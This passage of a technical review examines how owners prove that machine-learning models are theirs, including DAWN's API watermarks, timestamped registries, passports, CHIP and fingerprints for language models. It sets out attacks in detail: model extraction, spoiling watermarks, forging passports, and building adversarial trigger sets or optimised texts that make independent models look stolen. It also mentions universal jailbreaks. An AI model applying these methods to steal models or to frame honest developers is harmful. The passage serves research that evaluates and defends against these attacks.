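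| Owner first, thief later | Succeeds if the surrogate still carries the watermark | Fails, because the owner's model has the earlier date |
| Thief first, owner later | Fails, because the surrogate has the earlier date | Succeeds |
| Neither | Fails at the first check | Fails at the first check |
| Owner first, then the thief registers a fine-tuned copy | Succeeds if the watermark survived the fine-tuning | Fails, because the copy's new hash has a later date |

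In the second row, which is the dangerous case, the forged trigger set passes the fourth check because its labels are the real answers of the owner's model. It passes the fifth because the surrogate disagrees with all of those labels. The owner has no earlier hash to contest the result with, so the judge declares the original to be a copy of the surrogate.

Li and colleagues object that DAWN only awards the model to whoever registered first, so a thief who registers before the true owner has pirated it. They are right, but a careful owner can largely avoid the problem by registering the model before opening the API, when customers have had nothing to copy. The problem remains serious for models that went on sale unregistered and for models that an insider leaks before release. Liu and colleagues note that, apart from DAWN, most schemes don't explicitly mention timestamps, and some don't mention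 commitments at all. They consider timestamps easy to add, but for a model already on sale, a new timestamp can't show who had it first.

### What a date and a hash leave open

A hash identifies one exact set of parameters, so the hash of a fine-tuned copy won't match the original's hash on the board. Only the trigger set can show that the model is a copy.

The same limit affects honest developers. An owner who retrains the model behind the API every month must register each version and link new trigger sets to it. Suppose a developer registers a model in January, a competitor registers one in February, and the developer starts selling a fine-tuned version in March. If the competitor claims the March version is stolen, the developer can't rely on the January entry, because the judge looks up the hash of the model now behind the API.

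DAWN's rules also leave a gap for dishonest accusers, because they require the trigger set to be newer than the accuser's model but not older than the suspect's. An accuser who registered a model in January can therefore wait for an independent model to appear, search for inputs on which the two disagree, and register those as a trigger set in June. All five checks then pass, and the independent developer loses even with a registered model, unless its hash was registered before January. Szyller and colleagues describe this kind of search as a reason for a strict procedure, but their rules stop it only when the accuser registered after the victim.

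Liu and colleagues' general version of the procedure closes most of this gap by requiring the accuser to commit to the model and the trigger set together, with a commitment older than the suspect's. It does not stop accusers who prepare their evidence in advance. The rule also applies only if the suspect has a timestamped commitment, so developers who never register remain exposed to the simple search.

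DAWN could adopt the stricter rule, but this would put owners at some disadvantage. The trigger set comes from the thief's own queries, so the owner can't register it in advance. A thief who registers the surrogate before the owner next updates the board would escape, unless an earlier version of the trigger set was already large enough for a claim.

### Who runs the registry

*Regulating Ownership Verification for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Wang and Liew, 2021) compares two ways to organise registration. In the simpler one, the owner asks a central notary for a key to make the watermark with. The notary writes the date into the key, so a pirate who later retrains the model cannot change the date. But a verdict on ownership counts only among people who trust this notary. Anyone who compromises the notary puts every verdict at risk, and a flood of requests can shut the service down.

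The other arrangement is a network of volunteers. The owner signs and broadcasts hashes of the evidence, and the members agree on a date. In a dispute, the members run the test and vote on the outcome. A single corrupt member can't decide the case, but the owner has to show the evidence to many strangers. An eavesdropper can pass the trigger set to the thief, who retrains the model on random labels for those inputs, which destroys the watermark. Li, Wang and Liew call this a spoil attack and consider almost all existing watermarks vulnerable to it.

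One proposal is to plant several watermarks and reveal only one in each dispute. This works only if the model can hold several watermarks without losing much accuracy, and if destroying one leaves the others intact. With DAWN's kind of watermark, this would mean dividing an account's trigger set into parts, each of which would be weaker evidence than the full set.

DAWN combines the two arrangements. The dates are on a public board, but a single judge sees the evidence. Szyller and colleagues suggest running the judge's program in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that hides data from the rest of the machine. Their experiments test the watermark but not the registry.

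### Blocking a second mark during training

DAWN leaves the owner's model unmarked, but an owner who licenses the model file to customers needs a mark in the model itself. Li and colleagues set out to solve this problem in 2019.

Li and colleagues attribute piracy to how easily a trained network learns more. If the owner's watermark is just a set of memorised exceptions, a pirate can train the network to memorise others without disturbing its ordinary behaviour. Their method therefore ties the watermark to the normal task and trains the network on both from the start.

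Their mark is a small block of pixels, six by six in most of the tests. Normal pixel values run from 0 to 1, but the owner sets each pixel in the block to either +2,000 or −2,000, following a pattern of bits. The network must learn to classify a picture correctly even when it contains this block, which Li and colleagues call null embedding. When the block has all its signs reversed, the network must instead give one fixed label, whatever the picture shows. They call this true embedding. Training minimises

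ℓ(x, y) + α × ℓ(x with the reversed block, y_W) + β × ℓ(x with the block, y).

Here ℓ is the classification error, x a picture, y its correct label and y_W the fixed label. α and β weight the two parts of the mark.

Pixel values of 2,000 would normally swamp the rest of the picture, so training has to build the network's ordinary rules around ignoring this block. Li and colleagues hypothesise that a pirate who wants the network to ignore a different block has to break those rules first and then retrain it on its task. In one run on handwritten digits, accuracy fell to 10%, the level of guessing, within a few batches of the pirate's training. Even with all the training data, the pirate needed about ten times as much training as a new model would.

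The larger test covered six tasks, including speech recognition and the classification of movements from sensor data. Li and colleagues made ten marked models for each task and tried 50 pirate marks on each model. The pirate again had 5,000 training samples, or 2,000 for the speech and movement tasks. After the same amount of training that had defeated the older designs, the average results per task were:

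| Measure | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 87% to 99% | 11% to 36% |
| Pirate's watermark accuracy | About the level of guessing | 5% to 28% |

A mark must score at least 80% to pass. After ten times more training, the models were still broken and the pirate's marks were still too weak. Gentler training on the digits kept ordinary accuracy above 90%, but the pirate's mark stayed below 20%.

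This protection has little effect on the model's ordinary accuracy. Accuracy fell by two percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by less on the other tasks, except for two where it rose slightly.

Li and colleagues derive the mark from a digital signature to prevent recovery and searching. The owner signs a text containing an identifier and a timestamp, and hash functions turn the signature into the bit pattern, its position and the fixed label. The judge checks the signature with the owner's public key before testing the model. A pirate who discovers the block cannot claim it without a signature that produces it.

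Li and colleagues say that finding such a signature is infeasible because it would mean reversing SHA-256, the hash function they use. But the mark keeps only a small part of the hash. On the 28-by-28-pixel digits there are 2³⁶ bit patterns, 484 positions and ten labels, or about 3 × 10¹⁴ possible marks. A pirate who knows the owner's mark could look for a matching signature by trial and error. This would take a lot of computation, but far less than reversing SHA-256. A larger block would make the search much harder.

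A pirate might also try random signatures until one passes. Li and colleagues generated 1,000 random marks for each task, and none passed on unmarked models, but somebody who holds the model file can test millions.

### Passports

Another way to tie ownership to the normal task is a passport, a secret input that the network needs in order to work properly. *CHIP* credits the idea to Fan and colleagues, who proposed it in 2019. They changed the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network in a suitable range. Such a layer computes

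x̂ = γ × (x − μ)/σ + β,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its input x, and the network normally learns the scale γ and the offset β directly. In a passport layer, γ and β come from the passport instead. The network runs the passport through the filters of the preceding layer and averages the result. With a wrong passport, γ and β are wrong too, and accuracy drops. The owner also trains the filters so that the signs of the scale factors spell out a text such as "Copyright to Alice".

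In this first scheme, customers receive a version with ordinary scale factors and need no passport. In a dispute, the judge puts the owner's passport layers into the suspect's model, then checks its accuracy and reads the signs. This requires access to the suspect's parameters.

Li and colleagues criticised the scheme in the same year. The paper that proposed passports already showed that an attacker can reverse-engineer one that works, and nothing links a working passport to a particular person. *CHIP* tested a strong version of this attack on four earlier passport schemes. The forger has the genuine passport and 30% of the training data, and uses optimisation to find a very different passport that keeps the accuracy high and the signs the same. Against Fan and colleagues' scheme, the forged passport gave AlexNet 89.45% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 89.50% for the genuine one, and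 every sign matched.

A later scheme, Trapdoor Normalization, makes the signs depend on a hash of the passport. A forged passport can still produce the right signs in the network, but the judge can see that its hash doesn't match them. Every new passport needs a new set of signs, though, so an owner who wants a separate passport for each customer has to retrain the model for each one.

*CHIP* avoids the retraining by using a chameleon hash, a function that computes a hash from a message and an extra number. For anyone who has only the public key, finding two inputs with the same hash is as hard as it is with an ordinary hash function. But the holder of the secret key can easily calculate an extra number that gives any new message the same hash as the old one.

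The owner's message is a digest of the owner's passport, and the extra number encodes the copyright text. The chameleon hash of the message and the number determines the signs in the network. For each customer, the owner makes a new passport, adjusts a small part of the network to fit it, and uses the secret key to calculate a number that produces the same signs. The customer's number looks random, and only the owner's can be decoded into readable text.

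The judge runs four tests:

- The model must be accurate with the claimant's passport.
- At least 95% of the signs in the model must match the claimed ones.
- At least 95% must also match the chameleon hash of the passport and the number.
- The number must decode into a meaningful copyright text, which stops a customer from posing as the owner.

Against *CHIP*, forged passports again reproduced all the signs. Accuracy fell by 13.7 percentage points on average, but on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet it was still 82%, which a lenient judge might accept. The hash is a stronger barrier than the drop in accuracy, because for the forged passports it matched only about half of the signs, as random bits would. Training a protected model took about three and a half times as long as training an unprotected one, and its accuracy was almost the same.

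These results assume that the judge knows which public key is the owner's. A pirate who created a new pair of keys would hold the secret key and could make the hash match signs they chose. Putting new signs into the model would still be difficult, because in *CHIP*'s tests changing 10% of them ruined the model's accuracy. The pirate's calculated number would also not normally decode into readable text. But without a record of the owner's key, the judge can rely on only three of the four tests.

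### Combining dates with resistant marks

Registration doesn't help an owner whose mark no longer passes the test. In Li and colleagues' attack on the digit classifier, the owner's watermark accuracy fell to 48.8%. A judge who requires more than 50% would reject the claim before comparing any dates, and the pirate would hold the only valid mark. Null embedding prevents this by making the owner's mark very hard to overwrite.

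Null embedding's protection depends on the judge's rules. Li and colleagues assume that the pirate follows the same procedure as the owner. Null embedding offers no protection against a pirate who instead presents a list of the model's ordinary mistakes as evidence, because this requires no training. The judge must either refuse that kind of evidence or compare dates.

Null embedding has a more basic problem when a model is copied through an API, because it identifies whoever carried out the initial training, and in extraction that is the thief. The owner's block is unlikely to pass to the surrogate, because ordinary queries don't contain pixel values of 2,000. Li and colleagues list extraction among the attacks that produce a model without the watermark, though they argue that its benefits are limited. The thief can also build a null embedding into the surrogate from the start. If the judge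 treated this as proof of origin, the thief would win with a mark that the owner could neither remove nor overwrite. Passports have the same weakness, since the thief can train the surrogate with passport layers too. The owner of an extracted model therefore has to rely on a mark carried by the API's answers, and on having registered the original before the thief registered anything.

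## False claims against independently trained models

Registration settles which of two claimants had a model first, but it gives little protection to a developer who trained a model honestly and is then accused by someone with an older commitment. Liu and colleagues showed that the accuser needs no access to the developer's model. The accuser registers images that will fool almost any classifier for the task, waits for a competitor to release a classifier, and then claims that it is a copy of their own.

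### The general form of a claim

Liu and colleagues put the 16 schemes they surveyed into one format. A claim consists of a set of inputs, their chosen labels, any auxiliary information the scheme needs, and a timestamped commitment. The commitment covers all of these, plus the accuser's identity and model. The judge accepts the claim if four things are true:

- The accuser's own model gives enough of the chosen labels.
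- The suspect's model does too.
- The commitment matches what the accuser has handed over.
- The commitment is older than the suspect's, if the suspect has one.

"Enough" means a share above a decision threshold T, which corresponds to 1 − e in DAWN. In most schemes, a label counts only if it is wrong for the picture, because any competent model would give the correct one. Two of the surveyed schemes, frontier stitching and BlackMarks, lack this requirement, so an accuser can register ordinary pictures with their correct labels.

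The judge checks the trigger set but not how the accuser made it. An honest owner makes one by giving some pictures arbitrary labels and training the model to memorise them, but a dishonest accuser can skip the training and register pictures that models already get wrong.

### Pictures that fool models nobody has trained yet

An adversarial example is a picture with small changes that make a network misclassify it, although a person still sees the same thing. To make one, an attacker calculates how each pixel should change to make a wrong label more likely, changes all the pixels slightly in that direction, and repeats. The result often transfers, meaning it also fools other networks, including some with a different architecture and different training data. Attackers normally use transfer against models they cannot inspect, but Liu and colleagues use it against models that have not been trained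 yet.

Their accuser needs data of the same kind as the future suspect's, such as other photographs of the same ten classes. With this data, the accuser trains a model F_A and a set 𝓕 of further models, then takes 100 pictures and chooses a wrong label y for each. Over 100 small steps, the accuser changes each picture x̂ to reduce

L(F_A(x̂), y) + (1/|𝓕|) × Σ L(F(x̂), y), summed over the models F in 𝓕.

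L is the classification error against the wrong label, so a low total means that all these models give that label. A picture that fools ten different models will probably fool an eleventh. No pixel may change by more than 16, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255, so the picture stays easy to recognise.

If the scheme accepts any wrong label, the accuser's task is easier. The accuser can alter the picture until it is misclassified and record whichever wrong label results, without aiming for a particular one.

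The attack takes little compute. For CIFAR-10, making the trigger set took about 14 minutes on one graphics processor, and training the ten extra models took 18 minutes each, for a total of a little over three hours. The accuser can reuse the trigger set against every later model for the same task.

### Why the chance formula no longer applies

Under DAWN's formula, an innocent model with m classes has a 1/m chance of matching each label. With ten classes and 100 items, the chance of 94 or more matches would be about 6 × 10⁻⁸⁶. But innocent models in Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment matched 94.3 of the 100 labels on average.

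The arithmetic is correct, but 1/m holds only if the claimant chose the labels without regard to how models respond to the pictures. Allowing for a dishonest accuser means replacing 1/m with p, the chance that an innocent model gives the chosen label to a picture the accuser selected. The optimisation raises p from about 0.1 to about 0.94, and an innocent model is then practically certain to pass a test that requires half the labels to match. A larger trigger set would make this false match even more certain, because it lowers the chance of passing only when p is below the threshold.

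The timestamp doesn't solve this problem, because it proves only that the accuser didn't fit the trigger set to this particular model. The accuser may still have fitted it to all models for the task.

### Adapting the attack to six schemes

Liu and colleagues attacked six schemes, with small changes for each:

- In the scheme of Adi and colleagues, any wrong label will do, so the accuser uses the easier method.
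- A "blind" watermark by another group requires trigger pictures that look almost the same as ordinary ones. Adversarial examples already do.
- Conferrable fingerprints, by Lukas and colleagues, are adversarial examples that fool copies of the owner's model but not independent models. An honest owner trains both kinds of model and searches for pictures that separate them. The accuser leaves out the part that spares independent models.
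- Entangled watermarks use one label for all the trigger pictures, so the accuser has to aim for that label.
- In DAWN, the keyed hash dictates each wrong label, so the accuser has to aim for a different one each time.
- Dataset inference has no chosen labels. It tests whether a model treats the owner's training data differently from public data, judging by how far the inputs lie from the model's decision boundaries. The accuser alters the supposed training data so that it lies unusually far from the boundaries of any model.

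DAWN poses a further obstacle because it hashes a summary of each picture, and the labels no longer fit if the changes alter that summary. More than 88% of the pictures kept the same summary, and the accuser can discard the rest. Liu and colleagues leave out DAWN's fifth check, which runs the trigger set on the accuser's own model, and discuss a similar test only as a possible addition. An honest owner's model should score low on such a test, but the accuser's model would score high because the pictures are designed to fool it. Liu and colleagues argue that the accuser could still pass by training the model to classify the pictures correctly before registering it. This should be easy, since networks can memorise a hundred arbitrary labels.

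### Where the judge sets the threshold

The judge has to fix one threshold for all claims before any arrive. To do so, the judge plays the part of an honest owner, trains a model, makes a trigger set for it, and sees how other models score. Liu and colleagues compare three rules:

- The independent threshold is the highest score among several models that the judge trained independently.
- The extracted threshold is the lowest score among several copies of the judge's marked model.
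- The mixed threshold is the average score of independent models and copies together. Liu and colleagues consider it the most sensible in practice.

For Adi and colleagues' watermark on CIFAR-10, the three values are 10%, 48% and 29%. At 10%, a thief has to erase almost the whole mark to escape, but an innocent model is falsely accused if it matches the mark by chance slightly more than the judge's own models did. Raising the value to 48% makes a false accusation much less likely, but a thief can then escape by weakening the mark to 47%.

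The extracted thresholds are higher than they would be for copying through an API. The judge's copies start from the original's parameters and continue training on its answers, so they stay very similar to it. A copier who has only the API must train a new network, which usually keeps much less of any mark planted in the original during training. To catch that copier, the judge would have to lower the threshold, which would make false claims easier.

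### How often the false claims succeeded

The accuser and the suspect used separate halves of CIFAR-10 and different architectures. All values in the table are percentages. For dataset inference, they are normalised effect sizes, which measure how differently a model treats the two kinds of data.

| Scheme | Independent threshold | Mixed threshold | Extracted threshold | False claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
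| Adi and colleagues | 10.0 | 29.0 | 48.0 | 94.3 |
| Blind watermark | 23.0 | 61.5 | 100.0 | 94.3 |
| Conferrable fingerprints | 28.0 | 57.5 | 87.0 | 94.3 |
| Entangled watermarks | 1.8 | 32.9 | 64.0 | 69.3 |
| DAWN | 1.0 | 38.5 | 76.0 | 69.3 |
| Dataset inference | 90.0 | 81.4 | 72.8 | 100 |

Every false claim exceeds the mixed threshold. Some scores repeat because several schemes share the same kind of attack picture, so the table shows three separate successes rather than six. The thresholds for dataset inference are in the opposite order because independent models trained on similar data can score up to 90% without any attack. Szyller and colleagues had already described this fault in 2023.

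According to Liu and colleagues, even the extracted threshold prevents false claims only for the blind watermark. Their figures show a second exception, since DAWN's score of 69.3% is below its extracted threshold of 76.0%. The margin is small, though, and DAWN's scores in two other tests were above the threshold. The score was 100% when the suspect used the accuser's architecture with different data, and 78.3% when it used the same data with a different architecture. DAWN's usual rule also requires only half the labels to match, so even 69.3% would support a false claim under that rule.

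The blind watermark's exception is weak evidence about its security, because the watermark's threshold is 100% and a claim must score above the threshold. Read literally, this rule means that no claim could succeed, even against an exact copy.

A threshold can reject false claims and still identify every stolen copy only if false claims score lower than stolen copies. No threshold can do both for Adi and colleagues' watermark, because the false claim scored 94.3% and the weakest stolen copy scored 48%.

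Liu and colleagues repeated the attack on ten classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and on Amazon Rekognition, a commercial image-analysis service. For Rekognition, they trained the accuser's model on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity faces. They did not know Rekognition's architecture or training data.

| Scheme | ImageNet: mixed and extracted thresholds | ImageNet: false claim | Rekognition: mixed and extracted thresholds | Rekognition: false claim |
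|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adi and colleagues | 23.5, 32.0 | 72.6 | 42.4, 59.0 | 68.4 |
| Blind watermark | 65.0, 100.0 | 72.6 | 55.5, 56.0 | 68.4 |
| Conferrable fingerprints | 30.0, 46.0 | 72.6 | 28.5, 36.0 | 68.4 |
| Entangled watermarks | 37.5, 63.0 | 87.6 | 2.9, 2.0 | 68.0 |
| DAWN | 42.5, 82.0 | 87.6 | 26.0, 45.0 | 68.0 |
| Dataset inference | 69.6, 62.6 | 100 | 14.1, 8.2 | 99.9 |

Amazon's service rated one unaltered portrait female with 99.8% confidence and the altered version male with 99.9%. The entangled watermark's result on faces proves little, because copies of the watermarked model scored no higher than independent models and the thresholds are close to zero. The other face results are more worrying because they involve a deployed product that the accuser could access only through its API.

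A false claim can succeed even when the accuser's model is less accurate than the suspect's. On CIFAR-10, an accuser whose model had 75% accuracy could beat every scheme's mixed threshold against a suspect model with 86.3% accuracy. But the accuser needs suitable data, so models trained on rare or private data, such as unusual medical records, may be safe. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not test it.

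### Countermeasures and what they cost

The simplest remedy is for the judge to run the accuser's trigger set on other models. Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge train several models independently and reject the claim if the trigger set makes all of them look stolen. In effect, the judge measures p for this trigger set instead of assuming it is 1/m. The test exposes trigger sets designed to fool every model, and an honest accuser's set should pass easily.

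The judge needs suitable training data and computing time for this, though Liu and colleagues point out that the same models can be used in many disputes. An accuser might file repeated claims to learn how the judge's models behave, then prepare a trigger set that doesn't implicate them but still implicates other models. The judge therefore has to limit the number of claims or make each one expensive. This would only slightly burden honest owners, because they rarely go to court.

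This test depends on timestamps. If the suspect never registered their model, the accuser can make adversarial examples that fool only that model. The judge's models respond to them normally, so the trigger set looks legitimate. Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model with a timestamp, so this weakness currently affects practically everyone.

The judge could also generate the trigger set, so that the accuser can't choose the pictures. For a watermark, the owner must ask the judge for pictures before training each model, even if no dispute follows. Fingerprints are more convenient, because the owner can register just the model and leave the trigger set until a dispute arises. In *iSeal*, a scheme for language models, the judge assigns both the test questions and the expected answers. Having the judge generate the tests doesn't work for DAWN, where customers supply the inputs, or for dataset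 inference, where the accuser can tamper with the training data in advance.

Verifiable computation lets someone prove that a program ran correctly without the judge having to run it again. An accuser could use it to prove that the trigger set came from the prescribed procedure. This would not prevent false claims based on watermarks, because the procedure begins with the owner's free choice of pictures. A dishonest accuser can start with adversarial examples and truthfully prove every later step. A fingerprint is calculated from the model, so the proof could cover it, but it would also have to cover the model's training, or the accuser could manipulate the model before calculating the fingerprint. Liu and colleagues believe such a proof would take far too much computation.

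Developers can protect themselves with adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the false claim's score from 94.3% to 32.5%, but it also lowered the model's ordinary accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%. Training also takes 3 to 30 times as long. The reduced score is still above the mixed threshold of 29% for Adi and colleagues' watermark, though well below those for the blind watermark and conferrable fingerprints. The accuser can also make larger changes to the pictures, at the risk that the judge notices them. It seems unfair to ask honest developers to accept a worse model to protect themselves from false claims.

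Another defence is to remove possible adversarial changes from each input before the model classifies it, but Liu and colleagues call this too slow for a live service. Customers could also sign their queries so that an accuser could not alter them afterwards, but this defence applies only to DAWN.

Testing on the judge's own models seems to be the best of these options because it works for several kinds of evidence and puts the burden on the court rather than on every developer.

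### Easy pictures and targeted fingerprints

Some fingerprints compare how two models respond to the same pictures, for example how similar their probabilities are, instead of relying on wrong labels. They treat a small distance between the responses as evidence of copying. *FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) attacked three such methods by changing the pictures to make the correct answer more obvious, the opposite of what Liu and colleagues did. If two good classifiers are both almost certain that a picture shows a dahlia, their responses will be nearly identical even if neither is a copy.

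The models were trained on 102 kinds of flowers and 120 breeds of dogs. The table shows the average distances from the original model, so a smaller distance looks more like copying.

| Method and task | Independent models before attack | Independent models after attack | Reused models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDiff, dogs | 0.131 | 0.093 | 0.108 |
| ModelDiff, flowers | 0.114 | 0.083 | 0.092 |
| Zest, dogs | 0.177 | 0.114 | 0.095 |
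| Zest, flowers | 0.161 | 0.098 | 0.072 |
| SAC, dogs | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.079 |
| SAC, flowers | 0.094 | 0.092 | 0.081 |

Shao and colleagues conclude that all three methods are vulnerable. The evidence is clear for ModelDiff, where the attack makes independent models appear closer to the original than reused models do. With Zest, independent models move much closer to the original but remain farther from it than reused models on average, so whether a false claim succeeds depends on the threshold. SAC barely separates the two groups even without an attack. However, the attack used only one simple step per picture, and a stronger attack might do better.

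They blame false claims on the freedom these methods give the accuser. Any response counts as a fingerprint if both models share it, and good models share many responses. Their remedy is for the owner to choose a target in advance, a string of 256 bits such as a 16-by-16-pixel logo. The owner changes the test pictures until the model's responses encode the string, and also optimises them on modified copies of the model so that the string carries over to copies. The owner then registers the model, the pictures and the string. The judge reads the string from the suspect model's responses and accepts the claim if few enough bits are wrong.

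The bits can be read with either FIT-ModelDiff or FIT-LIME. FIT-ModelDiff uses 256 pairs of pictures, each an original and its altered version. For each pair, it computes the cosine similarity of the model's two outputs, subtracts cos(π/8), about 0.92, and takes the sign of the result as the bit, +1 or −1. FIT-LIME masks parts of a picture, as the same group's explanation-based watermark does. It uses 256 blocks and takes each bit from the sign of a block's estimated effect on the model's uncertainty.

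For the threshold τ, Shao and colleagues require

Σ C(k, d) × (1/2)ᵏ ≤ κ, summed over d from 0 to ⌊τ × k⌋,

where k is the number of bits, d the number of wrong bits, and κ the acceptable chance of a false match. With k = 256 and κ = 10⁻⁹, τ is 0.316, so up to 80 bits may be wrong.

This is DAWN's formula for two classes, and it has the same gap. The proof assigns each bit a one-half chance of matching because the accuser knows nothing about the independent model. Liu and colleagues' accuser didn't know the suspect's model either, but could still predict its answers. The formula limits accidental matches but provides little assurance against an accuser who selects the pictures. Shao and colleagues concede that they have no formal proof of resistance to false claims.

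Their experiments are more encouraging. Both methods recognised all 48 reused models, including eight made by extraction, and flagged none of the 144 comparisons with independent models. IPGuard, an older fingerprint based on adversarial examples, wrongly flagged 30.6% of those comparisons, and SAC flagged 39.6%. Shao and colleagues also tested an accuser who optimises the pictures on independent models to make the string appear in every model. The error rates on independent models hardly changed, and all stayed above the threshold. However, this accuser's additional models were ImageNet classifiers and models derived from them. Liu and colleagues set a harder test by giving their accuser up to ten models trained for the suspect's exact task.

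FIT-ModelDiff's definition also seems to allow an easier way to cheat. If the accuser doesn't alter a picture, its two versions are identical, so their cosine similarity is 1 and any model gives +1. A target with +1 for 176 of its 256 bits would therefore match every model closely enough to pass. A judge could prevent this by requiring about equal numbers of +1 and −1, but the definition allows any string.

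Results from APIs that return only the top label also cast doubt on the coin-flip assumption. Under that assumption, an independent model should get about 128 of the 256 bits wrong. With FIT-ModelDiff, the independent models averaged only about 94 wrong bits, and coin flips would produce a count that low less than once in 50,000 attempts. None of the independent models passed, but the margin was much smaller than the formula suggests.

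### False claims against language models

Fingerprints for language models can also support false claims when the accuser chooses the input. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) demonstrated this on HuRef, which computes a fingerprint from a model's parameters and a piece of text. A program searched for text that would make Qwen1.5-7B look like a copy of Llama2-7B, an unrelated model. It started with random texts, replaced some of the tokens, kept the texts that made the two fingerprints most similar, and combined them. After 100 rounds, the similarity had risen from 28% to 95%.

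The program needed both models, so it could only run after the suspect's model existed. Requiring the accuser to register the text before then would stop this attack. It would not stop an accuser from using a text that makes many models look alike, but Zhang and colleagues did not search for such a text.

They also tested REEF, which compares the models' internal representations of a set of texts. When Llama2-7B was compared with seven unrelated models, scores ranged from 0.19 to 0.24 on factual questions but from 0.59 to 0.68 on film reviews. An accuser could therefore pick the texts that give the highest score. Zhang and colleagues say this practically destroys REEF's safety margin. That seems too strong, because modified versions of Llama2-7B scored above 0.92 in the published comparison, and a judge could require everyone to use the same texts.

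Their own method, SELF, uses no input text. It multiplies two matrices from each of the model's early attention layers and calculates the singular values and eigenvalues of the products. These values stay the same if a thief reorders or rescales the parameters in certain ways that leave the model's answers unchanged. On a benchmark of 65 models, SELF classified 99.6% of the comparisons correctly, although Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold on the same benchmark.

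SELF protects against accusers who manipulate inputs, but the judge needs the parameters of both models. It is meant for modified or merged models. A surrogate trained on an API's answers starts with different parameters and need not reproduce the values SELF compares, so SELF is little help against extraction.

Other methods need only API access to the suspect model. TRAP, for example, adds an optimised string of characters to a question so that the owner's model gives a pre-set answer while other models answer randomly. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses TRAP alongside FIT-Print, which it presents as a way to reduce false claims. FIT-Print's tests on text cover only GPT-2 and BERT, two old and small models, and measure whether the owner can recognise them. Zhang and colleagues argue that targeted fingerprints make false claims harder but not impossible,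 because targeted adversarial examples can also transfer between models. They report no experiment of their own on this.

The usual reliability tests use honestly made prompts, so they don't show whether a dishonest accuser could make a false claim succeed. *SRAF* (2025) optimises prompts to trigger a chosen answer in the Llama-2 family. In nearly all settings, these prompts worked less than 5% of the time on eight other model families, and at most 6% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B. This is good evidence against accidental matches. But a dishonest accuser would optimise the prompts for as many families as possible. Universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat the safeguards of many models, suggest that this could work.

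Evidence from outside the model may help. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) acknowledges that its method could support false ownership claims, but argues that courts would also want training records, computing logs or electricity bills. Such records would expose a pirate who never trained the disputed model, but not the accuser described by Liu and colleagues, who did train a model and can produce genuine bills for it.

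The innocent developer's records are more useful here because they can show that the suspect's model was trained independently. Proof-of-learning, a 2021 method, saves intermediate versions of the model and the data used at each stage, so that a judge can check the records by repeating parts of the training. But Liu and colleagues note that later attacks forged these records for less than the cost of the original training. If a judge accepted such records as a complete defence, a thief could forge them to escape a true claim.

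## Linking a copy to the account that made the queries

Once a judge accepts that a model is a copy, the owner usually wants to know which customer made it. A mark planted during training can't identify the customer, because every copy carries the same mark. DAWN aims to meet its linkability requirement (W4) by putting a different set of errors in each customer's answers.

### One trigger set for each account

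DAWN uses the same keyed hash for every customer, and the hash depends only on the input, so accounts collect different trigger sets only because they send different inputs. Suppose one customer sends 100,000 photographs of birds and another sends 100,000 photographs of cars. DAWN alters about 27 answers for each, and the two trigger sets share no photographs. A surrogate trained on the bird answers memorises only the wrong bird labels, so it tests positive with the first account's trigger set and negative with the second's.

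Storing a trigger set for every account takes little space. Szyller and colleagues put their largest set at 3.9 megabytes, so a million sets of that size would take about four terabytes.

They argue briefly that a copy can be linked to the account that made the queries because different clients send different queries and so get different watermarks. They did not test this. Each of their surrogates had a single copier, and they do not report checking any surrogate against another account's trigger set.

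### Searching through a million accounts

An owner who already suspects a particular account needs to test only that account's trigger set on the suspect's model. Otherwise, the owner has to test every account's set, which makes a match by chance more likely. To correct for this, DAWN's judge multiplies the probability of a chance match by the number of trigger sets registered for the owner's model. Owners therefore gain nothing by testing thousands of sets in private and showing the judge only the one that passed.

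Correcting for the number of accounts tested requires few extra wrong answers. For the 256-class classifier, 21 trigger items would be enough to keep the chance of a lucky match below 2⁻⁶⁴ in a single test, and the owner needs 27 to keep it below that level across a million accounts.

The search itself is more of a burden. For 100,000 accounts, a first pass with five items from each set cuts testing from seven hours to an hour and a quarter. At e = 0.5, a set passes if at least three of its five items match. With 256 classes, an unrelated account's set will pass by chance about six times in ten million.

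The first pass can miss the copier's account, though. If the surrogate has a watermark accuracy of 93.5%, as the Caltech surrogate did, the first pass misses the account about once in 400 searches. Adding noise to the pictures cut that surrogate's watermark accuracy to 51.6%, so if the judge has to add noise, the first pass misses the account almost half the time.

A suspect would also probably notice a search this large, and could slow it down or block it. For a million accounts, the first pass alone requires five million queries to the suspect's API, fifty times as many as the extraction took. Szyller and colleagues assume that the judge pays nothing for these queries.

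The owner can shorten the search by starting with the heaviest users, since few other accounts have enough trigger items to support a claim. At DAWN's rate for this classifier, a customer who sends 1,000 photographs receives on average 0.27 altered answers. Many small accounts have no trigger set, and some have a single item, which an unrelated model matches one time in 256. If a million accounts had one item each, nearly 4,000 would match by luck. The judge therefore has to reject small sets, which protects occasional customers but makes it hard to trace a copier who sends few queries from each account.

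### When two customers send the same pictures

The correction for a million tests accounts only for chance matches, not for an innocent customer who sent some of the same pictures as the thief. DAWN gives both accounts the same wrong answer to the same picture, so the picture goes into both trigger sets, and the surrogate has memorised the wrong label.

Szyller and colleagues don't calculate how often this would incriminate someone, but the arithmetic is simple. Let s be the share of the innocent account's inputs that the thief also used, A the surrogate's watermark accuracy, and m the number of classes. The share of the innocent account's trigger set that the surrogate matches is then, on average,

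s × A + (1 − s)/m.

The first term comes from the shared pictures and the second from chance matches on the rest. With many classes, the second term is negligible, and the account reaches the 50% needed for a match when s is about 0.5/A, which is a little over half for the Caltech surrogate. For a ten-class surrogate with perfect watermark accuracy, an s of 44% is enough because chance matches are more common.

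These are averages, and a set of 27 items can easily land above or below its average. For the Caltech surrogate, the chance of flagging an innocent account rises as follows:

| Share of inputs the thief also used | Average match | Chance that the account is flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19% | 0.01% |
| 30% | 28% | 0.8% |
| 40% | 38% | 9% |
| 50% | 47% | 37% |
| 60% | 56% | 75% |

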